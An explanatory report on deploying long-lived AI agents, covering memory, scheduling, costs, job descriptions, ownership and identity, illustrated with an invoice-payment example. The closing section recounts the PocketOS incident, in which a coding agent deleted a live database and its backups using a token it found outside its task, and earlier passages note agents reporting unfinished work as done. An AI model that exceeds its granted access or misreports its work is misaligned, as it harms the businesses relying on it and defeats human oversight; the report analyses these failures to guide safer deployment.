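# Running long-lived AI agents as workers with state, responsibilities and handoffs to people

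## What a long-lived agent is

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Many agents run for a few minutes to answer one request and then stop for good. A long-lived agent keeps the same job for days, weeks or months. It starts when an event occurs, such as an email arriving, does a little work, and stops until the next event.

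Running a long-lived agent is in some ways more like filling a job than installing a program. Someone has to decide what the job is, who is accountable for it, where to keep the state of the work, and when the agent must stop and ask a person. Most of these choices arise because the model's working memory is short and most of the job is waiting.

### The loop and its short memory

Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, observes that most agents are built around the same loop, from coding agents such as Claude Code to personal assistants such as OpenClaw. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, sends the model a goal, which is the outcome a person wants, and a list of tools, which are actions such as searching a mailbox, reading a database or sending a payment request. The model replies with text that names a tool and the details to give it. The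 harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text, and calls the model again. This repeats until the model replies that the task is finished, needs something it cannot get yet, or reaches a limit on time or cost that the harness enforces. The period from when the agent wakes to when it stops is called a run.

The model normally learns nothing during a run. It has access to the goal, its earlier steps and their results only through the text the harness sends with each call. That text has to fit in the context window, which is the amount a model can read at once. Tool results are often long, so the window fills. Osmani points out in *Long-running Agents* (2026) that even a window of a million tokens (words or parts of words) fills, and that the model's performance declines well before the limit, an effect engineers call context rot.

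The usual remedy is to replace the older text with a summary. Suppose an agent that pays bills is first told to phone the supplier whenever the bank details on an invoice have changed. The first summary might shorten this to "check bank details," and the second might drop it. Osmani, a practitioner, calls this kind of drift the most common reason agents do things nobody asked for, though he gives no count. He also reports that Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, found summaries inadequate for very long jobs, so its harness discards the whole context and rebuilds it from a structured file.

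Each new run starts with an empty context window, so the agent loses everything from earlier runs unless the harness preserves it. Osmani quotes Anthropic's comparison of this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with "no memory of what happened on the previous shift."

Programmers found a crude way around this, called the Ralph loop. In its simplest form, it is a short script that picks the next unfinished task from a list in a file, builds a prompt from the task and any saved notes, and calls the agent. The script then tests the work, records what happened in a second file, updates the task list and starts again. The agent begins each round with no memory and gets what it needs from the files. The script runs tests because, as Osmani notes, models tend to report unfinished work as done.

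### What lasts from one run to the next

An agent is long-lived when it keeps one identity, one job and one body of stored state across many runs. Its identity is the name, accounts and permissions it uses with colleagues and outside systems. Its job is a continuing responsibility, such as paying the company's supplier invoices, whereas a short-lived agent would pay one invoice and stop. Its stored state includes files, notes and a record of where each task stands. A scheduled script, which is a program that starts at fixed times, may also run for years, but it has no built-in memory of its earlier runs. The definition leaves out the model because a company can replace it with a newer one and still have the same agent, provided that the identity, job and state carry over.

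Whether an agent is long-lived does not depend on how long it can work without a break. Osmani distinguishes "persistent agency," an identity that outlives any single task, from the ability to reason through many dependent steps and from a process that runs for many hours. He cites Anthropic's internal tests in which a Claude model wrote code for more than 30 hours. An agent that did this and then shut down permanently would not be long-lived in the sense used here, but one that worked for two minutes a week and stayed in the same role for a year would be.

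The second of those is closer to ordinary office work. Prakash describes an agent that keeps a manufacturer stocked with parts. It collects quotes from suppliers, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order, and waits three weeks for the goods. During the waits, the supplier may raise the price, ask a question, or fail to answer. The agent's process may restart, and messages may arrive late, twice, or never. Durable execution, a way of running programs that preserves the results of finished steps through a crash or a long wait, handles some of these problems.

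The economic case for long-lived agents also rests on waiting. Prakash argues that businesses have skipped work that needs someone's attention for weeks unless the return covered the cost of that attention, and that agents make more of this work worthwhile. He gives examples, such as guiding small customers through setup or tracking patients' referrals, but no figures. Lower costs are at least plausible, since an agent need not run its model while it waits. However, someone still has to check the work, which also takes attention.

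### Two products in ordinary use

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released two products of this kind in 2026. The first, released in April, was workspace agents, which a team builds once and shares. According to OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026), they run in the cloud, on a schedule or in response to requests in the messaging service Slack. Each agent has a workspace for files, code, tools and memory, and teams can correct it in conversation. OpenAI's accounting team built one that prepares parts of the month-end close, including journal entries and reconciliations, and attaches the underlying figures for review. Another agent pulls data every Friday and writes up the week's metrics.

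The builder of a workspace agent decides which tools and data it can use and which actions need approval. For example, OpenAI says a builder can require the agent to ask before editing a spreadsheet, sending an email or adding a calendar event. Two agents with the same tools may therefore stop for approval at different points.

Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, followed on September 29. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe them as "always-on," able to take on ongoing work and make progress between conversations. Each dot has its own cloud computer. It starts with context from ChatGPT's memory and learns how its user likes to work, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. The user can pause it at any time. It has access to the same memory whether the user writes to it in the app or by text message.

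The user also defines what a dot may do on its own, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before a dot acts. According to Riley's *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (2026), this check, called auto-review, applies to actions that could affect the user's accounts or share information. When a dot looks for useful work that nobody has requested, it has read-only access to the user's apps. Passing auto-review is separate from getting a person's approval, which happens at other points. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

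That example comes from *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's December 2, 2026 announcement that it was extending dots to Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that dots had begun with a more limited group because they need a lot of computing power. Agents of this kind are now an ordinary consumer and office product. OpenAI's announcements contain no figures on how many people give an agent a job and leave it there for months, or on how often the agents get things wrong, but the company tells users to review consequential work.

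Riley also reports that OpenAI previewed specialist agents, each with its own identity and credentials and one defined job. The jobs OpenAI tested internally included invoice processing.

### One invoice over nine days

Invoice processing is a good example because it is routine and involves several people, and mistakes cost money. Imagine a company that gives an agent the job of checking supplier invoices, getting them approved, paying them and sending each supplier a payment notice. One Monday an invoice for $12,400 arrives.

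| When | What happens | Agent active | Wait that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, Monday, 9:10 a.m. | An email with the invoice wakes the agent. It compares the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record, and finds a line of $1,150 for express freight that the order does not include. It hands the invoice to the buyer who placed the order. | 3 minutes | 3 days 5 hours, for the buyer and the supplier |
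| Day 4, Thursday, 2:00 p.m. | The buyer gives the invoice back with proof that a colleague had asked for express freight. The agent checks the total again and asks the finance manager to approve $12,400. | 2 minutes | 3 days 21 hours, for the manager |
| Day 8, Monday, 11:30 a.m. | The manager approves. The agent sends the payment request, but the connection times out before a payment number comes back. | 4 minutes | 21 hours, for the payment system's records |
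| Day 9, Tuesday, 9:00 a.m. | The records show one payment. The agent stores the payment number and sends the supplier its notice. | 2 minutes | None |

The agent is active for 11 minutes out of roughly 192 hours, or about one minute in a thousand. A faster model would therefore have much less effect on when the supplier gets paid than a manager answering on Thursday afternoon.

The table also shows why short memory matters in this work. Each row is a separate run that starts with an empty context window. On day 8 the agent needs a record that someone questioned the freight charge and settled it, and that the manager approved this invoice for this amount. The risk is greater on day 9. If the harness has stored the approval but not the attempt to pay, the new run starts with an approved invoice and no payment against it. Even if the model reasons correctly from that record, it could pay the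 invoice, possibly sending $12,400 for the second time.

### How far the comparison with a worker goes

Comparing this agent to a junior accounts clerk is useful up to a point, because companies already know how to write a job description, limit what a new clerk can spend and require a signature above a certain sum. An agent can also be responsible for a task, like a clerk. Once the record shows that the agent has an invoice, colleagues can leave the invoice alone and expect the agent to handle it.

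A long-lived agent needs a human owner, however well it does the work, because it cannot be held accountable for the tasks it holds. If the agent pays a fraudulent invoice, nobody can sue it, recover the money from it or discipline it in any way that would matter to it. The company or its insurer bears the loss, and a person has to explain what happened.

Memory is a less obvious difference. A clerk who argued with a supplier on Monday will remember it on Thursday without notes, but an agent may not. Products with a memory feature only partly solve this. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that the feature does not retain every detail, and in a separate post OpenAI acknowledges that saved memories tend to go stale and can become incorrect. Remembering can also cause errors. Osmani describes agents that pick up a shortcut from a few unusual cases and then apply it everywhere. For example,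 an invoice agent might stop questioning express freight charges after three turned out to be valid.

Anthropic's Project Vend was an early public example of such problems. For a month, an instance of Claude ran a small vending business in an office, managing stock, setting prices and dealing with suppliers. Osmani writes that it failed in informative ways and that a second phase went much better. He was less interested in the profits than in the odd lapses of coherence that appear when an agent has to maintain one identity for weeks. One small shop cannot show how common these lapses are, but it is a reason to doubt that skill at single tasks carries over to holding a job.

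OpenAI encourages teams to share a workspace agent that works well or duplicate it for new workflows, which is an advantage over hiring. But two copies with the same instructions and the same access to the payment system can both find the same unpaid invoice, and each can treat paying it as its job. Any error in the instructions is also in every copy. "The agent" in a job description must therefore mean one particular agent with its own identity, and each task should have only one holder at a time.

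### Approval pauses and handoffs

The invoice stopped twice for a person, in two different ways. From day 4 to day 8 it was in an approval pause. The agent still held the task, and the finance manager only had to decide whether the payment could go ahead. If the manager had forgotten, the agent would have been responsible for sending a reminder or trying someone else. Similarly, a dot prepares the refund request and then holds it until its user agrees.

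From day 1 to day 4 the invoice was the buyer's. That was a handoff, a transfer of the task itself, after which the receiver has to finish the work or give it back. The buyer had to find out who had ordered express freight, and could have ended up negotiating with the supplier or rejecting the invoice altogether. Meanwhile the agent had no business paying it. (Engineers also use "handoff" for the notes that one run of an agent leaves for the next. That is a matter of memory, and the task does not change hands.)

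A quick way to tell a question from a handoff is to ask who would be at fault if nothing happened for a week. Teams get into trouble when the agent and the person would answer differently. Suppose the agent sends the buyer the message "Please look at the freight charge on this invoice." The buyer takes it as a request for an opinion and replies "looks odd." If the agent has recorded a handoff, no one is now working on the invoice, and the team may not find out until the supplier calls asking for its money. The opposite mistake is worse. A buyer who believes the invoice is now theirs may settle it with the supplier and arrange payment, while the agent, which had only asked a question, takes the reply as a yes and pays the supplier a second time.

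## Choosing between a scheduled script, a workflow engine and a long-lived agent

The invoice in the example took four runs over nine days, and something had to start each run. A scheduled script starts at fixed times. A workflow engine moves each invoice through predefined steps. A long-lived agent wakes on an event, a message or a timer and loads the state it stored last time. A script is the simplest option and usually the cheapest, so it makes sense to check first whether one is enough.

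### What cron does and leaves undone

Cron is the standard scheduler on Unix and Linux. Its user writes a table with one line per job, giving the times and the command to run. According to the Linux manual page *cron(8)*, cron checks the tables every minute, starts any jobs that are due, and mails any output to the table's owner. A company could have cron start a payment script at 9:00 every morning. The script would read the mailbox, check new invoices, pay the ones a manager has approved, and exit.

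Cron does nothing more once it has started a script. Davidovič calls these launches "fire-and-forget" in *Distributed Periodic Scheduling with Cron*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability, and explains that cron needs to keep only its table of scheduled jobs through a restart. A job scheduled for 9:00 does not run if the machine is off at that time. A companion program, anacron, records each job's last launch time in a file and starts overdue jobs when the machine comes back on, but it handles only jobs that run daily or less often.

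Cron also starts a job on schedule when the previous run hasn't finished. tianpan.co's *Event-Driven Agent Scheduling*, a practitioner's blog post, describes a job that normally takes 45 seconds but takes 90 when the model provider is slow. If cron starts that job every minute, a slow run overlaps with the next one and two copies work on the same data. Two copies of the payment script could both find the same approved invoice.

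Unfinished work is harder to spot. A program signals success with an exit code of zero, but according to tianpan.co, an agent can time out, catch the error and exit with zero without having done anything. During a long wait, work can stay unfinished even when every run works correctly. If the finance manager is on leave for three weeks and a script checks for the approval every 15 minutes, the script will exit successfully 2,016 times while the supplier remains unpaid.

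Newer schedulers fix some of this. Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, lets users choose whether to allow overlapping runs of a job, skip the new run, or replace the old one. Replacement would be a poor choice for payments, because it could stop the script after it sent the money but before it recorded the payment. Users can also set a deadline after which a late run won't start. Even so, according to the documentation for Kubernetes' *CronJob*, one scheduled time may produce two jobs or none. If a job without a deadline misses more than 100 start times in an outage, which takes less than two hours for a job due every minute, Kubernetes logs an error and does not start a catch-up run.

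### Skipping a run or launching it twice

When a scheduler fails while launching a job, its replacement may be unable to tell whether the job started. It can launch the job again and risk running it twice, or leave it and risk not running it at all. The better choice depends on the job. In Davidovič's examples, a cleanup job that runs every five minutes can miss a run or run twice without harm, but a monthly payroll job should not be skipped and an email newsletter should not go out twice.

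Google's cron service generally skips a job rather than risk launching it twice. The owner can usually start a skipped job late, but can't unsend a duplicate newsletter. Skipping is also the better default for the invoice script, since a skipped morning delays a payment by a day, while a double launch could send $12,400 twice. But somebody has to notice the skipped run, which is why Davidovič tells owners to monitor their jobs. A company that prefers skipping therefore needs an alert for invoices close to their due date.

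Unlike ordinary cron, Google's service records the start and end of every launch on several machines. It identifies each launch by its scheduled time, so a replacement scheduler can look up whether Tuesday's 9:00 launch took place. The record covers only launches, so it doesn't show whether a 9:00 run that started on time paid all three of its invoices or only two.

### Writing the steps in advance

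A workflow engine records which step each item has reached. *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (2026) describes the traditional kind, in which people model the sequence of steps, the decision points and the assignments before any work starts. For an invoice, the steps might be to compare it with the order, ask the manager to approve it if the amounts agree, pay it, and send the notice. Each invoice goes through its own copy of the steps. If the machine restarts while an invoice is waiting for the manager, an engine with durable execution resumes it at that step.

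A workflow engine can still use a language model within a step, for example to read a badly scanned invoice. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 16 of its 20 case studies used predefined workflows of this sort. In one, the agent looked up insurance coverage, reviewed medical necessity and then identified risks. It worked through each step by itself but could not change the order. Teams said they accepted this constraint to get more control and reliability. The study is a year old, and teams may have loosened some of these constraints since then as models improved.

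When a task follows the same steps every time, using a model to work them out afresh wastes money. Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, had a script and an agent fetch breast-imaging reports from the same laboratory website for 69 patients, twice, a week apart. The script took 16 seconds per patient and the agent 207. Each report cost 3 cents with the script and almost 19 cents with the agent, and the script was slightly more accurate (98.9% against 96.5%). The agent ran on a small, older model. The website was stable, which suits a script; a redesign might have broken the script and left the agent working.

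A workflow engine requires somebody to know the steps in advance. *The Agent Board* (Hunt, Nguyen and Gill, 2026) concedes that durable execution engines solve the waiting problem properly, but objects that an agent may discover halfway through that one step is really forty, or that someone else has to redo an earlier one. Hunt, Nguyen and Gill work for Corvic, which built the alternative they describe, but the objection is fair. A workflow can include the branch "if the amounts differ, ask the buyer." The buyer may then answer that another department ordered the goods, that half of them went back, or that the supplier has merged with another company and changed its bank account. Someone could write a branch for each of these answers, but new cases would keep appearing.

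A company can also let an agent work out the steps of a task and turn them into a fixed workflow later. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that handles tens of thousands of network incidents a month. An agent investigates each new kind of incident. After at least ten successful runs, at least 90% of them with the same sequence of actions, the system can turn those actions into a mostly fixed workflow that calls the model only to interpret or classify. After 50 more successful runs, it can remove the model, once a person has reviewed the logic. Over eight months, the share of runs that used no model rose from zero to about 45%, and the agent cost per incident fell by more than 70%. When a firmware update changed the format of some output and broke a fixed workflow, the system gave that step back to the model until the new format had proved stable. These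 figures come from one organization and have no control group, and network faults probably repeat themselves more than disputes with suppliers do.

### How a long-lived agent wakes and sleeps

*Long-running agents*, a developer guide from the hosting company Cloudflare, describes how its platform runs long-lived agents. Each cycle begins with an event, which can be an email, a web request, a person opening the agent's page, a call from another program, or an alarm the agent set earlier. The platform uses the agent's name to route the event. It then starts the agent's program, loads its state from a small database that belongs to that agent alone, and passes it the event. After about two minutes without activity, the platform removes the program from memory, and the agent uses no computing power until the next event.

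A crash or a software update can remove the program at any moment, including the middle of a task. What the agent still has afterward depends on where it kept it:

| Survives sleep or a crash | Disappears |
|---|---|
| State that the program saved | Variables held only in memory |
| Tables in the agent's database | Timers running inside the program |
| Alarms set through the platform | Requests still waiting for a reply |
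| Saved checkpoints of unfinished work | Code that was waiting for that reply |

On day 4 of the example, the agent asks the finance manager for approval and saves a record of the request. Before it goes to sleep, it sets an alarm for Monday afternoon in case the manager has not replied. The manager's answer wakes it on Monday morning, and it cancels the alarm.

The table's right-hand column matters on Day 8. If the platform removes the program while it is waiting for a reply to the payment request, nothing receives the reply, so the agent has to record the attempt before it sends the request. The harness can then rebuild the model's reasoning from a saved plan or a short note on what the agent was waiting for.

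An agent that wakes only when an event arrives will stay asleep if the event never reaches it, a weakness that a timer does not have. In the system that Hunt and colleagues describe, a model reads the notes that waiting agents have left and decides which of them a new event concerns. In a simulation with 250 events that should have woken an agent, the model never woke the wrong one, but it missed nine, and those agents would have waited indefinitely. A daily alarm that triggers a check of every open item guards against this and adds little overhead.

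### What checking and waiting cost

Checking a mailbox at fixed intervals is called polling. A script that polls every 15 minutes runs 96 times a day, and an invoice that arrives at a random moment waits 7.5 minutes on average. If three invoices arrive in a day, at least 93 of the 96 runs find nothing new, while an agent that wakes on events wakes three times to receive them. If every invoice took four runs, like the one in the example, the agent would wake 12 times a day, an eighth as often as the script. The polling delay hardly matters when the manager takes four days, but the cost of polling can matter, depending on what happens at each check.

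If each check calls a model, the calls add up quickly. *Good to Go* (2026) counts 1,440 a month for one task that runs every half hour, so a check every 15 minutes means 2,880. Token use grows faster if the agent keeps its history, because it then rereads all its earlier checks each time. If one check uses *c* tokens and adds *h* tokens to what the model has to reread, *n* checks use *nc* + *hn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens. For a day of 96 checks, the second term is 4,656*h*.

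Hunt and colleagues simulated an agent waiting 24 hours for a job to finish, with one small model and several ways of waiting:

| How the agent waited | Average tokens |
|---|---|
| It checked every 15 minutes and kept its whole history | 152,025 |
| It checked every 15 minutes and saw only the current status | 11,881 |
| It left a note, and a second model woke it when the job ended | 923 |
| An ordinary script watched the job and called the agent once | 212 |

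When the wait increased from 12 hours to 24, the cost of checking without the history doubled, and the cost of checking with it rose 3.7-fold. The ordinary script was by far the cheapest method, cheaper even than the researchers' own product. The job was trivial, so the exact figures will not carry over to invoices, though the four methods would probably rank in the same order.

*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result on more realistic work. It gave agents 100 tasks on imitation websites, such as watching a jobs page and applying when a suitable post appeared. Some agents had a tool that paused them for a number of seconds they chose. Others had a tool that used ordinary code to check the page's text for changes every second, and called the model only when it found one. When the researchers stretched the tasks to as long as 40 minutes, the median task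 cost $4.65 with the pausing tool and $0.48 with the checking tool. The agents that paused also finished fewer tasks, 56 against 69, mostly because they gave up before the event happened. When they succeeded, they reacted about 16 seconds faster.

The winning tool also polled, and far more often than every 15 minutes. Polling uses a lot of tokens only when the model does the checking. A script that checks the mailbox 96 times a day and calls the model for three new invoices uses about as many tokens as an agent that wakes for three emails.

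A simple check can miss events that should wake the agent. *HiMe* (2026) tested a health agent that watches data from wearable devices and wakes when a simple statistical condition is met. This used 49 to 121 times fewer tokens than running the full analysis on a schedule, depending on the model. It caught more of the abnormal readings with two of the four models and fewer with the other two. An invoice agent that wakes only for emails with "invoice" in the subject line will miss the supplier who writes "June statement attached," so the condition should be loose enough to let some irrelevant mail through.

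Long-lived agents can incur server costs as well as token costs. Cloudflare gives the example of 10,000 agents that are each active 1% of the time. If each has its own server, the operator pays for 10,000 servers. If they sleep between events, about 100 are active at any moment. If they were active about one minute in a thousand, like the invoice agent, that number would be about ten. These are averages, and more invoice agents would be active at month-end, when invoices tend to arrive. The comparison also favors Cloudflare's product because it leaves out scheduled scripts, which don't need a server between runs either.

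Waking an agent also costs money. Model providers charge roughly a tenth of the normal price for text that a model has read recently, but this discount expires if the agent is inactive for too long. In tests reported in *Keeping the Cache Warm Pays* (2026), the discount on Anthropic's models was gone every time after ten minutes of inactivity. Waking an agent after four days therefore means paying full price for it to read its context, which is a good reason to keep the record short. Some agents also need a whole computer to themselves. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined 35,037 sessions of coding agents in ordinary use and found that the median session was working for only 20% of its lifetime, though its isolated workspace stayed allocated throughout.

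### The case for a schedule

tianpan.co's *Agents as Cron Jobs* argues that most of what companies call agents are background jobs "wearing a chat interface," and that a timer would serve them better. A scheduled run starts with a clean context, so it cannot drag along yesterday's failed attempts and outdated instructions. The scheduler can put a hard limit on its time, steps and tokens. If 96 runs a day may each spend at most 25 cents, the script cannot cost more than $24 a day. An agent that wakes on email needs a separate daily limit, because anyone who floods its mailbox can wake it as often as they like. Scheduled work can often wait, too, and Anthropic and OpenAI charge half price for requests that can take several hours.

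Restarts are also simple. An operator can stop a stuck run and let the next one begin. This is less of an advantage for long jobs. *Data Processing Pipelines*, another chapter of Google's reliability book, notes that scheduled data jobs usually save no intermediate progress, so killing one loses all its work. *Agents as Cron Jobs* recommends saving the state at every meaningful point so that the next run can continue from there.

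The team behind Bernstein, a system for coordinating coding agents, came to favor short runs after an earlier project in which it kept 12 agents in open sessions for about 47 hours. Agents that ran out of tasks often sat idle in their open sessions, and telling them never to sleep did not reliably prevent this. One agent posted 283 messages, most of them like "STARVING" and "FEED ME," and contributed no code. The agent that assigned tasks also stalled. The team judged three of the 12 agents reliable.

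Bernstein's *Agent Lifecycle Model*, a design proposal from March 2026, gives four arrangements scores out of five. Agents that start with one to three tasks and then exit scored 4.70, agents that exit after a single task 4.30, a hybrid 3.85, and open sessions 1.65. The scores come from one team, which had run only the open sessions. The other three scores were forecasts, with weights the team chose. The team blames the open sessions' messages about starving on prompts that described tasks as food.

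In that project, the open session failed. "Sleep" there meant a live session that had frozen, whereas a sleeping agent on Cloudflare has no session, only stored state and a way to wake it. Bernstein's preferred design keeps the task queue and the results in ordinary code outside the agents. A long-lived agent can work the same way, with short runs and a record that outlasts them.

### State and responsibility

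Suppose the company keeps its script on a 15-minute timer and adds three things. The first is a task record with a line for each invoice, showing its status, who has it, and what should happen next. The second is a lock, which stops a second copy of the script from starting while one is running and should expire on its own if the script crashes. The third is an escalation rule, under which the script writes to a named person in accounts if an invoice has been waiting on anyone for more than two days.

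This script can handle an invoice through all nine days. On Thursday it finds the buyer's reply, checks the record to identify the freight charge as the open question, and sends the manager a request for approval. On Saturday it finds no answer from the manager and alerts accounts. If it also keeps one identity and one continuing job, it is a long-lived agent for our purposes, even though cron starts it. It reacts a few minutes later than an agent that wakes on email, but the delay won't matter to accounts.

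Products combine scheduled runs with long-lived agents. Anthropic's "scheduled tasks" can start on a timer, on a request from other software, or when something changes in a code repository, and its documentation says the timer is optional. OpenAI's workspace agents can also run on a timer. OpenClaw's *Quick decision guide* describes a "heartbeat," every 30 minutes by default, when the agent checks its inbox and calendar together. It also describes standing orders, which give the agent lasting authority over a defined area of work. In Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, the scheduler tracks each run until it has recorded the output and its delivery, and checks for unfinished runs every time it wakes, even after a restart.

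The choice depends mainly on whether the next run can tell what the last one left unfinished and whether a stalled invoice will get a follow-up. The timer matters little. A plain script handles both unfinished work and stalled invoices badly. A workflow engine keeps track of unfinished work well, but it can follow up only on delays its author foresaw.

The answer may differ within one job. Most invoices match their orders and can go through a fixed workflow, which passes only the odd ones, like the invoice with the freight charge, to an agent. The examples in this table all come from the same accounts department:

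| Does the work span runs? | Can someone write the steps in advance? | Must someone answer for unfinished items? | Reasonable choice | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | No | Scheduled script | Copy yesterday's payments into a spreadsheet |
| No | Yes | Yes | Scheduled script, with an alert to a named person if it fails or does not run | Send the monthly payroll file to the bank |
| No | No | No | Scheduled script that calls a model, with limits on time and cost | Summarize the week's complaints from suppliers |
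| Yes | Yes | No | Workflow engine, or a script with a task record | Send new suppliers a survey and two reminders |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Workflow engine, with a named person for stuck items | Approve and pay invoices that match their orders |
| Yes | No | No | Scheduled script with a task record and a model | Follow suppliers' price changes and look into unusual ones |
| Yes | No | Yes | Long-lived agent with a human owner | Settle and pay invoices that do not match |

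## Giving the agent a defined job and a named owner

A company that sends its mismatched invoices to a long-lived agent has to write down what the agent's job is and who is responsible for the agent. A new clerk learns much of this from colleagues in the first few weeks, but an agent relies on its instructions, its stored state and the permissions on its accounts, and it may guess at anything these don't cover.

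### A job description for the invoice agent

Vendors have begun to sell agents for individual jobs. OpenAI (2026) introduced Presence, a product for customer service and internal work at large companies, and said each deployment starts with one specific job, such as resolving billing issues. The agent gets only the access that job requires, and the company deploying it decides when the agent needs approval and when a person takes over.

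An agent that keeps its post for months also needs entries for who owns it and how the post ends. In the invented company, the head of accounts is Helen Marsh, and she might write this:

| Entry | The invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Owner | Helen Marsh, head of accounts; deputy, Paul Brandt |
| Results | Pay every valid invoice once, in the right amount, by its due date, and send the supplier a notice with the payment number. Return every invalid invoice with a reason. |
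| Actions it may take | Read the invoice mailbox, compare invoices with orders and delivery records, write to buyers and suppliers, and send payment requests that the finance manager has approved |
| Spending limits | $25,000 per payment, $150,000 per week, and $20 per day on calls to the model |
| Data limits | Read-only access to orders, delivery records and the supplier list; no access to payroll or personnel files |
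| What it must refuse | Paying into an account that is not on the supplier list, splitting an invoice to stay under a limit, and following instructions written in an invoice |
| Whom it asks | The buyer about goods and prices, the finance manager about payments, the operator about technical faults, and Marsh about anything else |
| Review and end | Marsh reviews the post every quarter and whenever the model, the tools or the payment system changes. She can close it at any time. The agent sends no payments while it has no owner. |

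The results need the most careful wording. An agent told to "process invoices quickly" could meet that goal by never questioning a freight charge. In Marsh's version, a payment succeeds only if it is on time, correct and not a duplicate, and an invoice is unfinished until the supplier has its notice.

Ordinary software can enforce some of these entries, and those are the ones to rely on. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends that a company block a tool outright where it can, and not just tell the model to avoid it. The payment system can reject a request for $25,001 whatever the model writes. No software can recognize every instruction that a fraudster might hide in an invoice, so the company depends partly on the model there. If a fraudster did fool both the agent and the finance manager, the other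 limits would cap the company's loss at $150,000 a week, and the money would go to accounts already on its supplier list.

In one of IMDA's case studies, Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each cycle, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the caps on expense claims, and a limit on the total bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The agent receives only reference numbers, not salary or bank details. The description is Terminal 3's own, but the design has a clear advantage for a long-lived agent because nobody has to remember to withdraw authority that covers only one payroll cycle.

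### Owner, operator and approver

As the owner, Marsh is responsible for the agent's job, permissions and results. The operator, perhaps someone in finance systems, watches the agent's runs and can pause it when something breaks. The approver decides whether a single action goes ahead, as the finance manager did with the $12,400 payment.

Companies often merge these roles without meaning to. Suppose the agent matches an invoice to the wrong order and the finance manager approves the payment. The manager should answer for whether the request looked right, and Marsh for how the agent matches invoices and what evidence it puts in its requests. If the company has named only an approver, each wrong payment looks like one manager's mistake, and nobody notices that the agent has made the same error nine times. An operator can also become the owner by default. For example, an operator who responds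 to an alert on a Friday by pausing the agent is also deciding to pay 30 suppliers late, which should be the owner's decision.

In a small company, one person may have to fill two roles. But Marsh should not be both owner and sole approver, because she could then raise the payment limit and approve a payment to herself. Accounts departments divide these powers among human staff for the same reason.

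According to IMDA, the accounting and consulting firm PwC Singapore divides the work similarly for an agent system that drafts sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" is accountable for whether the company should use the system for this purpose and whether people oversee it properly. A risk team advises on access, a technical team builds and monitors the system, and specialists approve each draft before anyone relies on it.

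### An account of its own

Giving the agent Marsh's login is the quickest way to connect it to the company's systems, but it also gives the agent all of her permissions, including access to payroll. The logs list Marsh as the sender of every payment, so an auditor cannot tell her actions from the agent's. If she resigns, IT will close her account and the agent will stop mid-task.

IMDA recommends that each agent have a unique identity in a central register, and that logs show whether it was acting independently or for a particular user. It also recommends that the agent's permissions be narrow, limited in time, and no wider than those of the person who grants them. IMDA would let a company tie the identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent. The last two are weaker choices, because a department doesn't identify a person to call outside working hours, and a supervising agent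 still needs a person to answer for it.

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID service gives agents their own identities in a company's directory of accounts and requires each identity to have a human sponsor. Microsoft uses "sponsor" for what this report calls an owner, a business representative who answers for the agent's purpose and decides whether it is still needed, and "owner" for a technical administrator who looks after settings and credentials. Microsoft's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026) also describes a "manager," who can request access for an agent's user account but cannot change or delete the agent. Marsh would be the sponsor, so she could disable the agent, but only someone on the technical side could switch it back on.

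The rule guarantees that the agent has a named sponsor, but the sponsor may be the wrong person. According to Simform, a software company, the sponsor defaults to whoever created the agent. For the invoice agent, that could be a developer who has never handled an invoice and has not agreed to take responsibility for payments.

Having a sponsor also doesn't limit what an agent can do. Microsoft starts new agent identities with limited permissions, but the agent, its sponsor or its technical owner can request more. Tests of the service for Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) found no restriction on giving agents powerful roles in Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Marsh could be the registered sponsor of an agent that has far more access than its job requires.

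### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent used a single overly broad credential to delete PocketOS's live database and its backups in nine seconds. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments.

In *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, Aquino (2026) reconstructs the event from founder Jeremy Crane's public post and an interview. Crane had given a routine task to Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. While working in staging, a copy of the system meant for testing, the agent found mismatched login details. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion required a token, which is a password for software, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task.

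According to a summary on the news aggregator Bubbles, PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. But Railway accepted it for any operation, including deleting live data, and did not ask for confirmation. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) adds that the backups were on the same volume as the data, so one command destroyed both. PocketOS had written explicit safety rules into the agent's configuration, but these were instructions to the model, and Railway checked only the token.

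Accounts differ on how much data PocketOS lost. The OECD incident monitor's AI-written summary, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), refers to a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss." The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* reports that the company eventually recovered the data. According to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), Railway's chief executive helped restore data within an hour of joining the online discussion, but full reconstruction was still expected to take weeks. These accounts may describe the same recovery at different times.

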